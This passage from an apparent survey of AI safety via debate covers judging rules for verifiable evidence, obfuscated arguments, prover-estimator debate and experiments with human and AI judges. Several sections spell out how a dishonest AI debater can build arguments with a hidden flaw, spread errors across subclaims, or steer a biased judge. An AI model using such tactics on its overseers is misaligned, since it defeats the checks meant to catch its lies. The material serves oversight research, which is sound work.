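Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied agents whose true type limits what they can say, and worked out when the revelation principle still holds. A made-up example shows how it can fail. A French conversation club wants to admit intermediate and fluent speakers but not beginners. In a short interview, a beginner can pass as intermediate but not as fluent, and an intermediate speaker can pass as fluent. If the club admits everyone who seems at least intermediate, beginners get in. If it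 admits only those who seem fluent, it gets the members it wants, because the intermediate speakers exaggerate. No rule under which applicants present themselves at their true level can achieve this, because it would have to admit people who present themselves as intermediate, and beginners would then do the same.

The go-between argument fails here because a beginner could say "intermediate" and have the go-between play a fluent speaker, which the beginner could never do alone. This can't happen, and the principle holds, if A can pass as C whenever A can pass as B and B can pass as C. Green and Laffont call this the Nested Range Condition, and *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) describes it as necessary and sufficient. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) uses a similar condition to prove a version of the principle for AI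 agents that report over several periods.

Evidence that debaters can hide but not forge satisfies the condition if debaters have time to show all of it. A debater with ten documents can pass as one who has only six of them, a debater with those six can pass as one who has only three, and the debater with ten can also pass as the one with three. But if the judge has time for only four documents, a debater with ten can't prove that it has more than four, so the designer can't simply ask for the whole truth.

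*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) proves that finding the best rule without the principle is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This holds even with only two possible outcomes and agents who all want the same one.

### Heckett and Conitzer's debate game

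In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask how a judge should choose between two debaters whose evidence can be verified. In their running example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity, but has no time to study every case. Two economists know all the cases, and one favours an increase while the other opposes it. The politician asks each for four supporting examples and checks all eight. An economist who gives an example that doesn't support their side loses at once.

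Both economists can find four examples, so the politician learns nothing from seeing them do it. But the economist with more examples has more freedom in choosing the four, and the politician can use a rule to measure that freedom. For example, the politician could announce a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to be able to satisfy the preference.

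The model has four parts:

- The judge knows which scenarios are possible and how likely each one is, but not which is true.
- In each scenario, each debater has a set of submissions it can make, and one debater ought to win. A debater can also submit nothing.
- The judge announces a rule in advance. For every pair of submissions, it gives each debater's probability of winning.
- Both debaters then make one submission each, at the same time.

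Debates with several turns fit the model if a "submission" is a plan for what to say in every situation, though the number of possible submissions may then be enormous.

In each scenario the rule creates a zero-sum game between the debaters. Heckett and Conitzer define the error of the rule as the loss the judge should expect from wrong verdicts:

error = the sum over all scenarios s of P(s) × d(s) × w(s)

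Here P(s) is the probability of the scenario, d(s) is the penalty for a wrong verdict, and w(s) is the wrong debater's chance of winning, assuming both debaters play optimally. If d(s) = 1 for every scenario, the error is the probability that the wrong debater wins.

Each economist argues for a fixed side and can't lie, so there is no dishonest strategy to compare with honesty. Suppose instead that a debater could choose its side and its opponent took the other. If the rule's error were e, the debater would win with probability 1 − e on the right side and e on the wrong one. The incentive margin would average 1 − 2e, so a rule with a small error would also give debaters a strong reason to pick the right side.

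This definition applies when each debater knows which submissions the other has available. Heckett and Conitzer also study debates in which each knows only its own. More evidence can then hurt the debater who ought to win. Suppose the possible submissions are rock, paper and scissors, and this debater always has exactly the one that beats its opponent's. A judge who follows the usual rules of the game then makes no errors. If this debater has all three instead, it can no longer infer from its own submissions what its opponent has, and the judge errs at least one time in six under any rule.

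### Why tossing a coin can help

The best rule may leave some pairs of submissions without a definite winner. Heckett and Conitzer give an example, restated here with four cards: rock, paper, scissors and a star.

In 90% of debates, each debater holds one card, and the debater who ought to win holds the card that beats the other's in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, so the judge's rule has to follow that game's order. In another 6%, the debater who ought to win holds rock, paper and scissors, while the opponent holds those three and the star. In the remaining 4%, the debater who ought to win holds only the star, and the opponent holds rock, paper and scissors. A judge who sees a star played against a rock can't tell the last two cases apart.

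| The judge's rule for the star against another card | Error from the 6% | Error from the 4% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The star always wins | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| The star always loses | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| Toss a coin | 3% | 2% | 5% |

Making the star lose doesn't eliminate the error from the 6%, because both debaters still have rock, paper and scissors and each wins half the time. Tossing a coin is no worse for the 6%, and it halves the error from the 4%. Heckett and Conitzer prove that no rule without coin tosses has an error below 5.6%.

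In a variation on this example, the best rules also lead the debaters to randomise. One rule errs 5% of the time, while any rule that lets both debaters settle on a definite card errs at least 10% of the time. A learner then has to find the right mixture of cards instead of a single best one.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) describe a class of mechanism design problems with evidence in which the designer gains nothing by randomising and doesn't need to commit to a rule in advance.

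### How hard it is to find a perfect rule

A computer can calculate a proposed rule's error in time polynomial in the size of the game's description. Finding a good rule is harder. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a debate game has any rule with zero error is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that always finds such a rule quickly. The result holds whether or not the debaters know each other's options.

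The proof starts from the known NP-complete puzzle of deciding whether any setting of a panel of switches meets every condition on a list. One condition might be "switch 3 is on or switch 5 is off".

Heckett and Conitzer turn the puzzle into a debate. For each switch there is a scenario in which Alice ought to win, and she can declare the switch either on or off. For each condition there is a scenario in which Bob ought to win. He can point to any switch in the condition, and Alice can only declare settings that break it. If some setting meets every condition, the judge can let Alice win exactly when Bob points to a switch and she declares that switch's position in that setting. In the scenarios where Bob ought to win, he points to a switch whose position satisfies the condition, and Alice cannot declare that position. Heckett and Conitzer also show that any perfect rule reveals a setting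 that meets every condition. A fast way to tell whether a perfect rule exists would therefore also solve the switch puzzle.

In general, finding the smallest possible error is just as hard. But a designer who only wants a small error can often get one easily if the debater who ought to win has many more submissions to choose from.

### Thirty-two cases against eight

In the full version of the minimum-wage example, the politician knows of 200 historical periods and expects 40 of them to include an increase. Of those 40, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, and the politician wants the first to win. The first economist can choose four supporting cases in 35,960 ways, and the second in only 70. By asking for four cases at once, the politician turns an advantage of 4 to 1 into one of about 514 to 1.

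Under the simpler of Heckett and Conitzer's two rules, the politician publishes a random ranking of every submission either economist could make, and the higher-ranked of their two submissions wins. Each economist does best to submit their highest-ranked set of four. Between them they have 36,030 possible submissions, each equally likely to rank highest. The wrong economist has 70 of these and therefore wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.19%.

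The same formula shows how much the politician gains by asking for more cases:

| Cases from each economist | Possible submissions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 against 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 against 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 against 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 against 70 | 0.19% |

Each row adds two cases for the politician to check. If each side had to present nine cases, the politician would not need a ranking, because one economist has only eight.

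Under the other rule, the politician highlights each of the 129,369,900 combinations of an economist and a set of four periods with a probability of about 0.0045. A highlighted submission beats one that isn't highlighted. If both submissions are highlighted, the winner depends on a coin that the politician tossed in advance for that pair of submissions. If neither is, each economist wins with probability one half.

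On average, the economist with 32 cases has about 162 highlighted submissions, and the economist with 8 has about 0.3. About 73% of the time, the weaker side has no highlighted submissions and is almost certain to lose. When it has one, each of the stronger side's 162 has an even chance of beating it, and the chance that none does is one in 2^162. Even if the weaker side has two or three, the stronger side almost certainly has a submission that beats them all. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that the error is at most 0.0035%, which is less than a fiftieth of the error with the ranking.

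### What each rule demands of the debaters

Heckett and Conitzer leave open the question of when a judge can expect debaters to respond almost optimally to a large and complicated rule. They don't compare their two rules in this respect, but the two differ considerably, which matters for debaters that learn by trial and error.

Under the highlighting rule, the stronger economist has to know which highlighted submissions the weaker one has, and then find one that beats them all. The politician tossed a separate coin for every pair of submissions, so winning one debate doesn't make a submission more likely to beat a different opponent. If the stronger economist skips this work and picks any highlighted submission, the error rises to about 14%, because the weaker economist has a highlighted submission about 27% of the time and wins about half of those debates.

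Under the ranking rule, the best submission is the same whatever the opponent has, so playing it is a dominant strategy. Finding a fairly high-ranked submission also helps, even if it isn't the best. If the stronger economist looks at only k of its submissions, chosen at random, and plays the highest-ranked of those, it loses with probability 70/(70 + k) to an opponent who plays perfectly.

| What the stronger economist does | Error with ranking | Error with highlighting |
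|---|---|---|
| Looks at 1,000 of its submissions | 6.5% | about 14% |
| Looks at 10,000 | 0.7% | about 14% |
| Looks at all 35,960 | 0.19% | about 14% |
| Looks at all, and works out the opponent's best options | 0.19% | at most 0.0035% |

The highlighting rule is more accurate only in the last row. Two debaters running on the same model might well know each other's options, but they would still have to solve a new game for each question. With the ranking rule, a debater can improve by searching a little further each time. The ranking rule is probably the better choice for debaters in training, even where it is less accurate.

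If the debaters don't know each other's options, no rule can do much better than the ranking rule in general. The ranking rule errs with probability n/(m + n), where m is the number of submissions available to the debater who ought to win and n is the number available to the other. Heckett and Conitzer construct a game in which every rule errs with probability at least n/(2m), which is more than half the ranking rule's error probability.

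Both rules would be awkward to use in an ordinary debate. No person could consult a random order of 129 million submissions, though a program could calculate each submission's rank as it came in. In a debate with turns, the judge sees only the replies that the debaters actually make. Heckett and Conitzer point out that the judge then can't reward a debater for how it would have replied to a different argument, so the judge can't use some rules that are possible in theory.

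A more basic limitation is that both rules favour the side with more evidence, even when that side is wrong. Most people recover from a cold within a couple of weeks whatever they take. The seller of a useless cold remedy could therefore collect thousands of true reports from customers who took it and got better, while a critic might have only three careful trials showing that it does nothing. Under either rule, the judge could find every report and trial accurate and still pick the seller.

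## When honest debaters cannot find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Alice splits a false count in two and Bob points to a false half. To know which half is false, he has to be able to count the primes himself. He can do this quickly for numbers below 1,024, but for ranges of numbers with hundreds of digits, no known method would finish in a practical amount of time, and Bob could only guess. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters have a fixed amount, and a lie can take much less computation to build than to expose.

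### Honesty that a debater can afford

The earlier conditions for incentive compatibility compare honesty with every other strategy. For a debater with limited computing power, let S be the set of strategies it can actually carry out. The dominant-strategy condition becomes:

u(h, b, θ) ≥ u(a, b, θ) for every a in S, where h is also in S

The inequality is easier to satisfy than before, because lies that the debater can't compute no longer matter. The difficulty is that h must belong to S. If defending the truth takes a century of computing, a debater with one minute will learn to do something else. Soundness changes in the same way. Bob now has to be able to find a reply that stops a lying Alice, whereas before the reply only had to exist.

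Two debaters trained by self-play have about the same computing power, so under a useful guarantee, the honest one should be able to win with about as much effort as the liar uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure Bob's effort relative to Alice's. Alice can use any method from a given collection, and Bob's strategy must be a program of limited size that can call on the same methods.

### Obfuscated arguments

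Suppose x is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes of similar size. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x isn't prime, so both debaters know this. But nobody knows a fast way to find the two factors, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that.

Alice claims that x is prime. If x had factors, one of them would be no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could factor x by repeatedly halving the range, which he can't do, so he guesses. If he picks the wrong range, everything Alice says from then on is true. It takes about 1,024 halvings to reach a single number that the judge can test, so by guessing, Bob has about one chance in 2^1024 of arriving at the factor.

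This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can feasibly locate it. Bob can truthfully say that one of Alice's claims must be wrong and that he doesn't know which. A judge who accepts this objection will have to throw out every long argument, because a dishonest Bob could raise it against a correct one too. But ignoring it would mean accepting obfuscated arguments.

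Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020, didn't think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain the Miller–Rabin test and point out that nobody would expect to find a factor of x even if one existed. She was more worried about a method of constructing such examples, which seemed to work on any subject.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks another statement, A, that as far as either debater knows is as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true, and also that if A is true, F is true. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. Exactly one of the two claims is false, and Bob can't tell which without finding out whether A is true. A slightly more elaborate version of this step splits each claim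 in two again without adding another false one, so after ten rounds Alice has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

Barnes and her colleagues found the problem while having people debate physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. They chose judges who did well on a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could be evasive, or use an ambiguous word and decide later what it meant, so the researchers changed the rules to stop this. For example, they let a debater question one of its opponent's teammates about an earlier statement, and the teammate had to answer without having seen the rest of the debate.

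These changes did not prevent obfuscation. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and checking every step seemed to be the only way to find the flaw. Honest arguments were often just as long, and a single mistake could ruin them too.

The debates therefore showed that people can obfuscate ordinary questions without cryptography. They didn't show how often such obfuscation would work, and Barnes said she hadn't systematically tried the arguments on other experts. She has since become less sure of the recipe. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she called it "definitely plausible" that the recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

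### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a first solution in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Alice writes out her complete argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge, instead of breaking her claim down one step at a time. Bob reads it and points to a faulty step, and the judge looks only at that step. Reading the argument takes Bob about as much work as writing it took Alice, so an honest debater can always win without extra computing power. Alice can't use her trick with the 617-digit number, because she would have to write out nearly 2^1024 divisions.

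An honest Alice has to write everything out too. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an AI that has written a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the earlier example with 99 papers at each of five levels, the written argument would have about 9.5 billion entries, and the judge would read one of them.

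*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater. Instead, a single AI proves to a checker that it has correctly carried out a computation that relies on human judgements. Li and colleagues point out that the method needs the whole computation fixed at the start, so the AI can't break the problem down as it goes. The method also needs either a computation that tolerates a small share of wrong judgements or judgements with a special algebraic structure.

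### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the step-by-step breakdown, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of finding the false one. Alice, the prover, then chooses one of his estimates and bets on whether it is too high or too low. If she can't locate the flaw either, she has no good way to bet.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published the protocol in 2025 with an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and joined as authors. The protocol described below is the corrected version from July 2026.

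The designer chooses the number of levels d and a number ρ greater than 1, and sets r = 1/ρ. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. If it matches Alice's answer, she earns r^(d+1).
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into q subclaims, and an agreed rule determines when they make it true.
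4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. He might say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
5. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false. The agreed rule turns the results into a verdict v on the current claim, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. If Bob's earlier probability for the claim was p, Alice earns the stake times (v − p) if she said it was too low, and the stake times (p − v) if she said it was too high.
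6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 3.
7. After d levels, the judge checks the current claim directly, and v is the judge's verdict.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. The stake is r^d in the first round and grows by a factor of 1/r each round until it reaches 1 for the judge's check.

Step 5 tests whether Bob contradicts himself. Suppose he gave a claim a 90% probability, but his estimates for its subclaims imply only 60%. If Alice said that 90% was too high, she earns 0.3 times the stake on average. At the last step, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the judge's evidence, so Alice can't tailor it to the disputed subclaim.

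### One flaw among four

Let ρ be 4 and suppose there is only one level, so the stakes are 1/16 for the opening answer, 1/4 for the consistency test and 1 for the judge's check. The true answer is no, but Alice says yes. Her argument has four subclaims and holds only if all of them are true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which.

If Bob had to choose a subclaim for the judge to check, as in the older kind of debate, Alice would win three times out of four. Here, he gives her answer a probability of 0. He gives each subclaim 75%, and adds that exactly one is false. Alice earns nothing for her opening answer. Every random draw contains one false subclaim, so v is always 0, which agrees with Bob's earlier estimate, and she earns nothing from the consistency test either. She then has to pick a subclaim and bet. If she says that 75% is too low, she gains 1/4 when the subclaim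 is true and loses 3/4 when it is false. On average she earns:

3/4 × 1/4 − 1/4 × 3/4 = 0

Betting that 75% is too high also averages zero. Bob has made the lie worthless without finding the flaw.

Now suppose that all four subclaims are true, Alice knows it, and Bob gives the same estimates as before. She can pick any subclaim, say that 75% is too low, and gain 1/4 every time. Bob would have lost only 1/16 if he had accepted her answer from the start. The same estimates lead to a different result here because an honest Alice, unlike an obfuscating one, knows which way Bob is wrong.

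The protocol fails if Alice knows something that Bob doesn't. If she knows which subclaim is false, she can pick it, say that 75% is too high, and gain 3/4, which is 12 times what an honest Alice earns from an honest Bob. A commenter on the 2025 post asked about this case, and Irving replied that the two debaters must have the same heuristics. He expects the result to fail if Alice is a stronger or very different model, and suggests letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or context. Two copies of one model start out with the same knowledge, but training one as a prover and the other as an estimator may give them different knowledge.

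### Stable and unstable arguments

With more levels, a dishonest Bob can spread an error over many subclaims. Suppose there are two levels, so the stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Alice gives a true answer and supports it with four true subclaims, each of which rests on four more. Bob gives her answer a probability of 0, which saves him 1/64. He can then return to accurate estimates at once, or delay doing so by saying that exactly one subclaim is false.

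| When Bob's estimates become accurate | His error by then | Stake | What he pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First breakdown | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Second breakdown | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Never, so the judge corrects him | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |

Whatever the debater does, he loses four times what he saved, because each level divides his error by 4 and multiplies the stake by 4.

The designer must be sure that the error can't shrink faster than the stakes grow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's estimate for each subclaim is off by at most ε, his implied estimate for the conclusion is off by at most ρε. A conclusion that needs all four of its subclaims has a ρ of 4. A conclusion that needs a majority of 99 papers, when 66 support it, also has a ρ of roughly 4. But a conclusion that needs all 99 has a ρ of 99, because Bob can say that exactly one paper is wrong while being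 off by only 1/99 on each.

Suppose an honest Alice makes an argument of this last kind at both levels, with the stakes still set for a ρ of 4. Bob saves 1/64, or about 0.016, by doubting her answer. He then spreads the doubt over 99 subclaims at each level, so he is off by only 1 in 9,801 when the judge checks, and he loses about 0.0001. Bob therefore gains by rejecting a sound argument, and Alice gets almost nothing for telling the truth. The designer could set ρ to 99 instead, but an honest Alice would then be guaranteed only 1/99³, or about a millionth.

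Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. Instability leads the protocol to withhold rewards for right answers, but never to reward wrong ones, because a liar can't profit on average from an unstable argument. This is a narrow sense of "safety", since if the truth has only unstable arguments, honesty and lying both earn about zero, and training gives Alice no reason to prefer honesty.

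Prover-estimator debate has obvious trouble with mathematical proofs, because one wrong step invalidates a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in a language that a computer can check and use prover-estimator debate only for fuzzier subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and Irving also described how to make arguments stable by taking majority votes over independent pieces of evidence, based on an idea of John von Neumann's. But five newspapers that copied the same agency report are only one piece of evidence, and a judge may not know that they copied it. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. The corrected paper leaves this method out and lists as an open question which problems have stable arguments.

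### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem assumes that Alice knows the correct answer to every subclaim in her argument on all but a share γ of questions, and that the argument is ρ-stable on all but a share γ. If both conditions hold, then on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computing power Bob has.

The soundness theorem needs neither condition. Whatever Alice does, there is a Bob of limited size who ensures that:

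Alice's average payoff ≤ (share of her answers that are correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. If Alice is always wrong, she earns at most η.

The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probability estimates. He starts by treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. Suppose Alice can recognise subclaims about arithmetic, and 90% of these are true, but Bob gives each a 50% chance. She could profit by saying "too low" whenever she sees one, so the proof raises Bob's estimates for arithmetic, then repeats the process for any other pattern she could exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that after a limited number of corrections, Alice can gain at most a small amount from any pattern she can recognise.

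As they point out, nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The theorem proves that a good enough Bob exists but doesn't give a developer a way to find him.

Bob may also be very large. The bound on his size is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits. The factor 2^(3q) is 4,096 for four subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10^89 for 99. The bound is therefore useless for the example with 99 papers, even though that is the type of argument stability favours. A smaller Bob might exist, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small he could be.

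Combining completeness and soundness gives a theorem about Stackelberg equilibria with Alice as the leader. She has to lead because the proof constructs Bob's estimates for one fixed Alice. The designer picks ε. Suppose each completeness condition fails on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, η = ε/ρ^(d+1), and both debaters come within α of their best possible payoffs, with α < ε/ρ^(d+1). Then in every such equilibrium, Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly.

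To derive the factor of 5, measure payoffs in units of the honest payoff 1/ρ^(d+1). Alice could earn at least 1 − 2ε by being honest. If she answers a share γ of questions wrongly, Bob's best reply limits her to 1 − γ + ε, and a reply that gets Bob within ε of his best payoff limits her to 1 − γ + 2ε. Alice is also within ε of her own best payoff, so 1 − γ + 3ε must be at least 1 − 2ε, which means γ is at most 5ε.

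### How close to equilibrium is close enough

With two levels and a ρ of 4, an honest Alice is guaranteed 1/64, or about 0.016. If ε is 0.1, both debaters have to be within 0.0016 of their best payoffs, and even then the theorem only guarantees that Alice is right more than half the time. On a yes-or-no question, she could nearly match that by tossing a coin. Higher accuracy requires much smaller shortfalls:

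| Guaranteed accuracy | ε | Largest shortfall with two levels | Largest shortfall with five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.000024 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.00031 | 0.0000049 |
| 99% | 0.002 | 0.000031 | 0.00000049 |

Alice can lose more than 0.9 in a single debate. If she obfuscates at both levels, with four subclaims each time, and always bets that Bob's estimates are too low, her payoff averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.27. The 95% margin of error on her average shrinks to 1/64, the amount she would earn by being honest, after around 1,100 debates. A training algorithm has to detect this difference while the opponent is also changing.

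The bound on Bob's size is just as discouraging at these settings. For 90% accuracy with two levels, four subclaims and a 100-bit question, the formula gives 67 trillion, ignoring an unknown constant. Trained networks often do much better than such bounds suggest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will here.

Based on the theory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that a developer update Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against something close to his best reply. Bob's estimates could come from the probabilities that a language model gives to the words "true" and "false", or from asking it the same question many times. They also suggest using Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked, since it should fall below a known threshold when it hasn't. This check only works if Bob is well trained, because a dishonest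 Alice can get just as high a payoff against a badly trained Bob. Brown-Cohen and Irving call designing a training setup the biggest empirical question, and they think the protocol as written may be too restrictive for training.

### Whether a better protocol could widen the margin

Li and colleagues handle the same class of problems by having Bob pick subclaims at random, so he doesn't have to state probabilities. He gives each subclaim a weight and picks it with a chance proportional to that weight. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum equals ρ. If the conclusion needs all four subclaims, each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 4. In the example with 99 papers, where 17 errors overturn the majority, each of the 66 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/17 and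 ρ is about 3.9.

This Bob only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together. He doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true or what kind of liar she is. If the sum of the weights is above the limit set in advance, she loses immediately. The guarantee also holds on each individual question, while prover-estimator debate only works on average over many questions. In theory, this protocol is therefore the better of the two.

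But its margin also shrinks by a factor of ρ with every level, and Li and colleagues prove a lower bound that shows this is hard to avoid. In their setting, where only human judgements can check the smallest claims, a protocol that uses one judgement per debate can't have a margin above 1/ρ^d.

Bob could do better if he could work out the smallest claims for himself. Li and colleagues hope that a future protocol might use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Another way around the limit would be to look inside the process that produces the judgements, as some results about mathematical proof systems do with computer programs. Li and colleagues consider this implausible for human judgement, because nobody can read how a person reaches a judgement the way they can read a program's code.

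### Has the obfuscation problem gone away?

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate, but in her comments on the 2025 post she wrote that it shouldn't be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She also thought the words "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title were a bit misleading. The 2026 version keeps the title, but the claim in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem.

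Jacob Pfau disagreed. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should change their views significantly, because the new result confines the problem to completeness. Barnes replied that she had always considered it a completeness problem. Anyone can stop obfuscated arguments from winning by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look just like them, and she didn't think the protocol did this for her original examples.

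Barnes also objected that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition is slightly looser. It lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so an argument with four necessary steps now qualifies, but one with hundreds still doesn't at any ρ that leaves a usable payoff. Barnes therefore seems to be right that the original problem remains for long, fragile arguments. But the protocol rewards a stable argument even if Bob couldn't have found a flaw in it, so it does more than reject whatever looks suspicious.

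How much this matters depends on how often honest debaters have stable arguments. Barnes thought the honest side in her physics debates might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But she also mentioned Paul Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. The evidence that one of its translations is right might be spread across many small patterns in the text, with no compact argument for it.

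Pfau suggested testing the question by showing the debaters a textbook proof that the judge can't see. The debaters then argue about whether the proof uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could describe another correct proof, so an honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

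Both protocols also assume that the judge gets the final claim right. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people always found gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which ones the judge sees, so she could steer the debate towards the judge's prejudices. Bob would lose whether he contradicted the judge or himself. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. If people are systematically biased, he wrote, the answers could be wrong even if the judge examined every branch of the argument. This problem arises whether or not training finds the equilibrium.

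## Whether real judges reward the honest side

Bob can refute a lie perfectly and still lose if the judge doesn't recognise the refutation. The protocols in the last two sections avoid this problem by assuming that the judge checks evidence and decides the smallest claims correctly. Real judges run out of time, misread arguments and have opinions before the debate starts.

### A careful judge with too little time

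In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) let the designer of a debate choose the question, the permitted answers, the language, the arguments allowed at each point, when the debate stops, which fact the judge checks and the debaters' rewards. She can't change how likely each state of the world is, what the true answer is, or which facts the judge is able to check. The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the true one. If the true chance of rain is 90% and a debater who said 60% wins, the error is 0.3.

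In their simplest game, each debater has N turns and reveals one true fact per turn. The judge updates its beliefs correctly on each fact but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it. A debater's score rises as its own answer gets closer to the judge's final belief and falls as its opponent's answer does. The highest-scoring answer is therefore the judge's final belief.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if all five of its cables are sound. All five are sound, but the judge starts by giving each one a 50% chance of being so. One debater shows the judge sound cables, while the other talks about the paint. If each debater has five turns, the judge sees all five cables and the true answer wins. Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer always wins when each debater has N turns and the answer depends on no more than N facts, because either debater can reveal all of them. With four turns each,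 the judge sees four sound cables and thinks the bridge has a 50% chance of being safe. Both debaters then do best to answer 50%, although they know the bridge is safe. With one turn each, the best answer is about 6%.

Unlike Easterbrook's car buyer, this judge doesn't ask why nobody has pointed to a broken cable. The rules also stop the honest debater from saying "all five are sound" and leaving its opponent to find an exception. Kovařík and Carey think such broad claims are probably critical to debate's success.

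Some questions are harder to settle by debate. If a light has five switches and flipping any one of them turns it on or off, you can't tell whether the light is on from the positions of only four. A judge who expects most switches to be off will change its mind each time a debater reveals one that is on, so the last speaker has a large advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this by reversing the speaking order. If that changes the judge's final belief by δ, the worst-case error is at least δ/2. An opponent can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely explanation, making the honest debater use a turn to address it.

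When the facts are independent evidence, such as replies from separate survey respondents, a fact's weight doesn't depend on when the judge hears it. Speaking order then doesn't matter and the debaters have a single best answer, though that answer can still be wrong if one side has a lot of evidence left when time runs out.

### The number that measures the incentive

Most experiments assign the true answer to one debater and a false answer to the other, then report how often the judge is right. If the debaters are copies of the same model, this rate, w, is also the true side's win rate against an equally skilled opponent. For a debater that knows the truth, the incentive margin from the earlier worked example is w − 50%. If one debater is much better than the other, the win rate mostly measures skill.

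Many papers emphasise how much debate improves the judge's accuracy over some baseline, which is different from how often the judge rewards the honest side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known science and technology, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The judges answered before and after reading each debate. The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. They did not give the AI judges in the table any such beliefs.

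| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after (w) | Margin for the true side |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 7.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 40.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 28.9 points |

The human judges learned the most from the debates but gave the debaters the weakest incentive to argue for the truth. Debate seems to have made Claude Sonnet 4 a less accurate judge (p = 0.068), though the true side still won almost four times out of five. But both AI judges already knew most of the answers, and a developer doesn't need debate for questions like that. The human result is closer to the intended use, because without debate those judges would have done worse than chance.

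The incentive to be honest is also uncertain, because it depends on whether the judges' true accuracy is above 50%. The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but the percentages fit a group of only 92 people, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. The margin of error would be about 10 points, so the experiment can't rule out that judges give honesty no advantage. Groups of people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% under a weighted vote.

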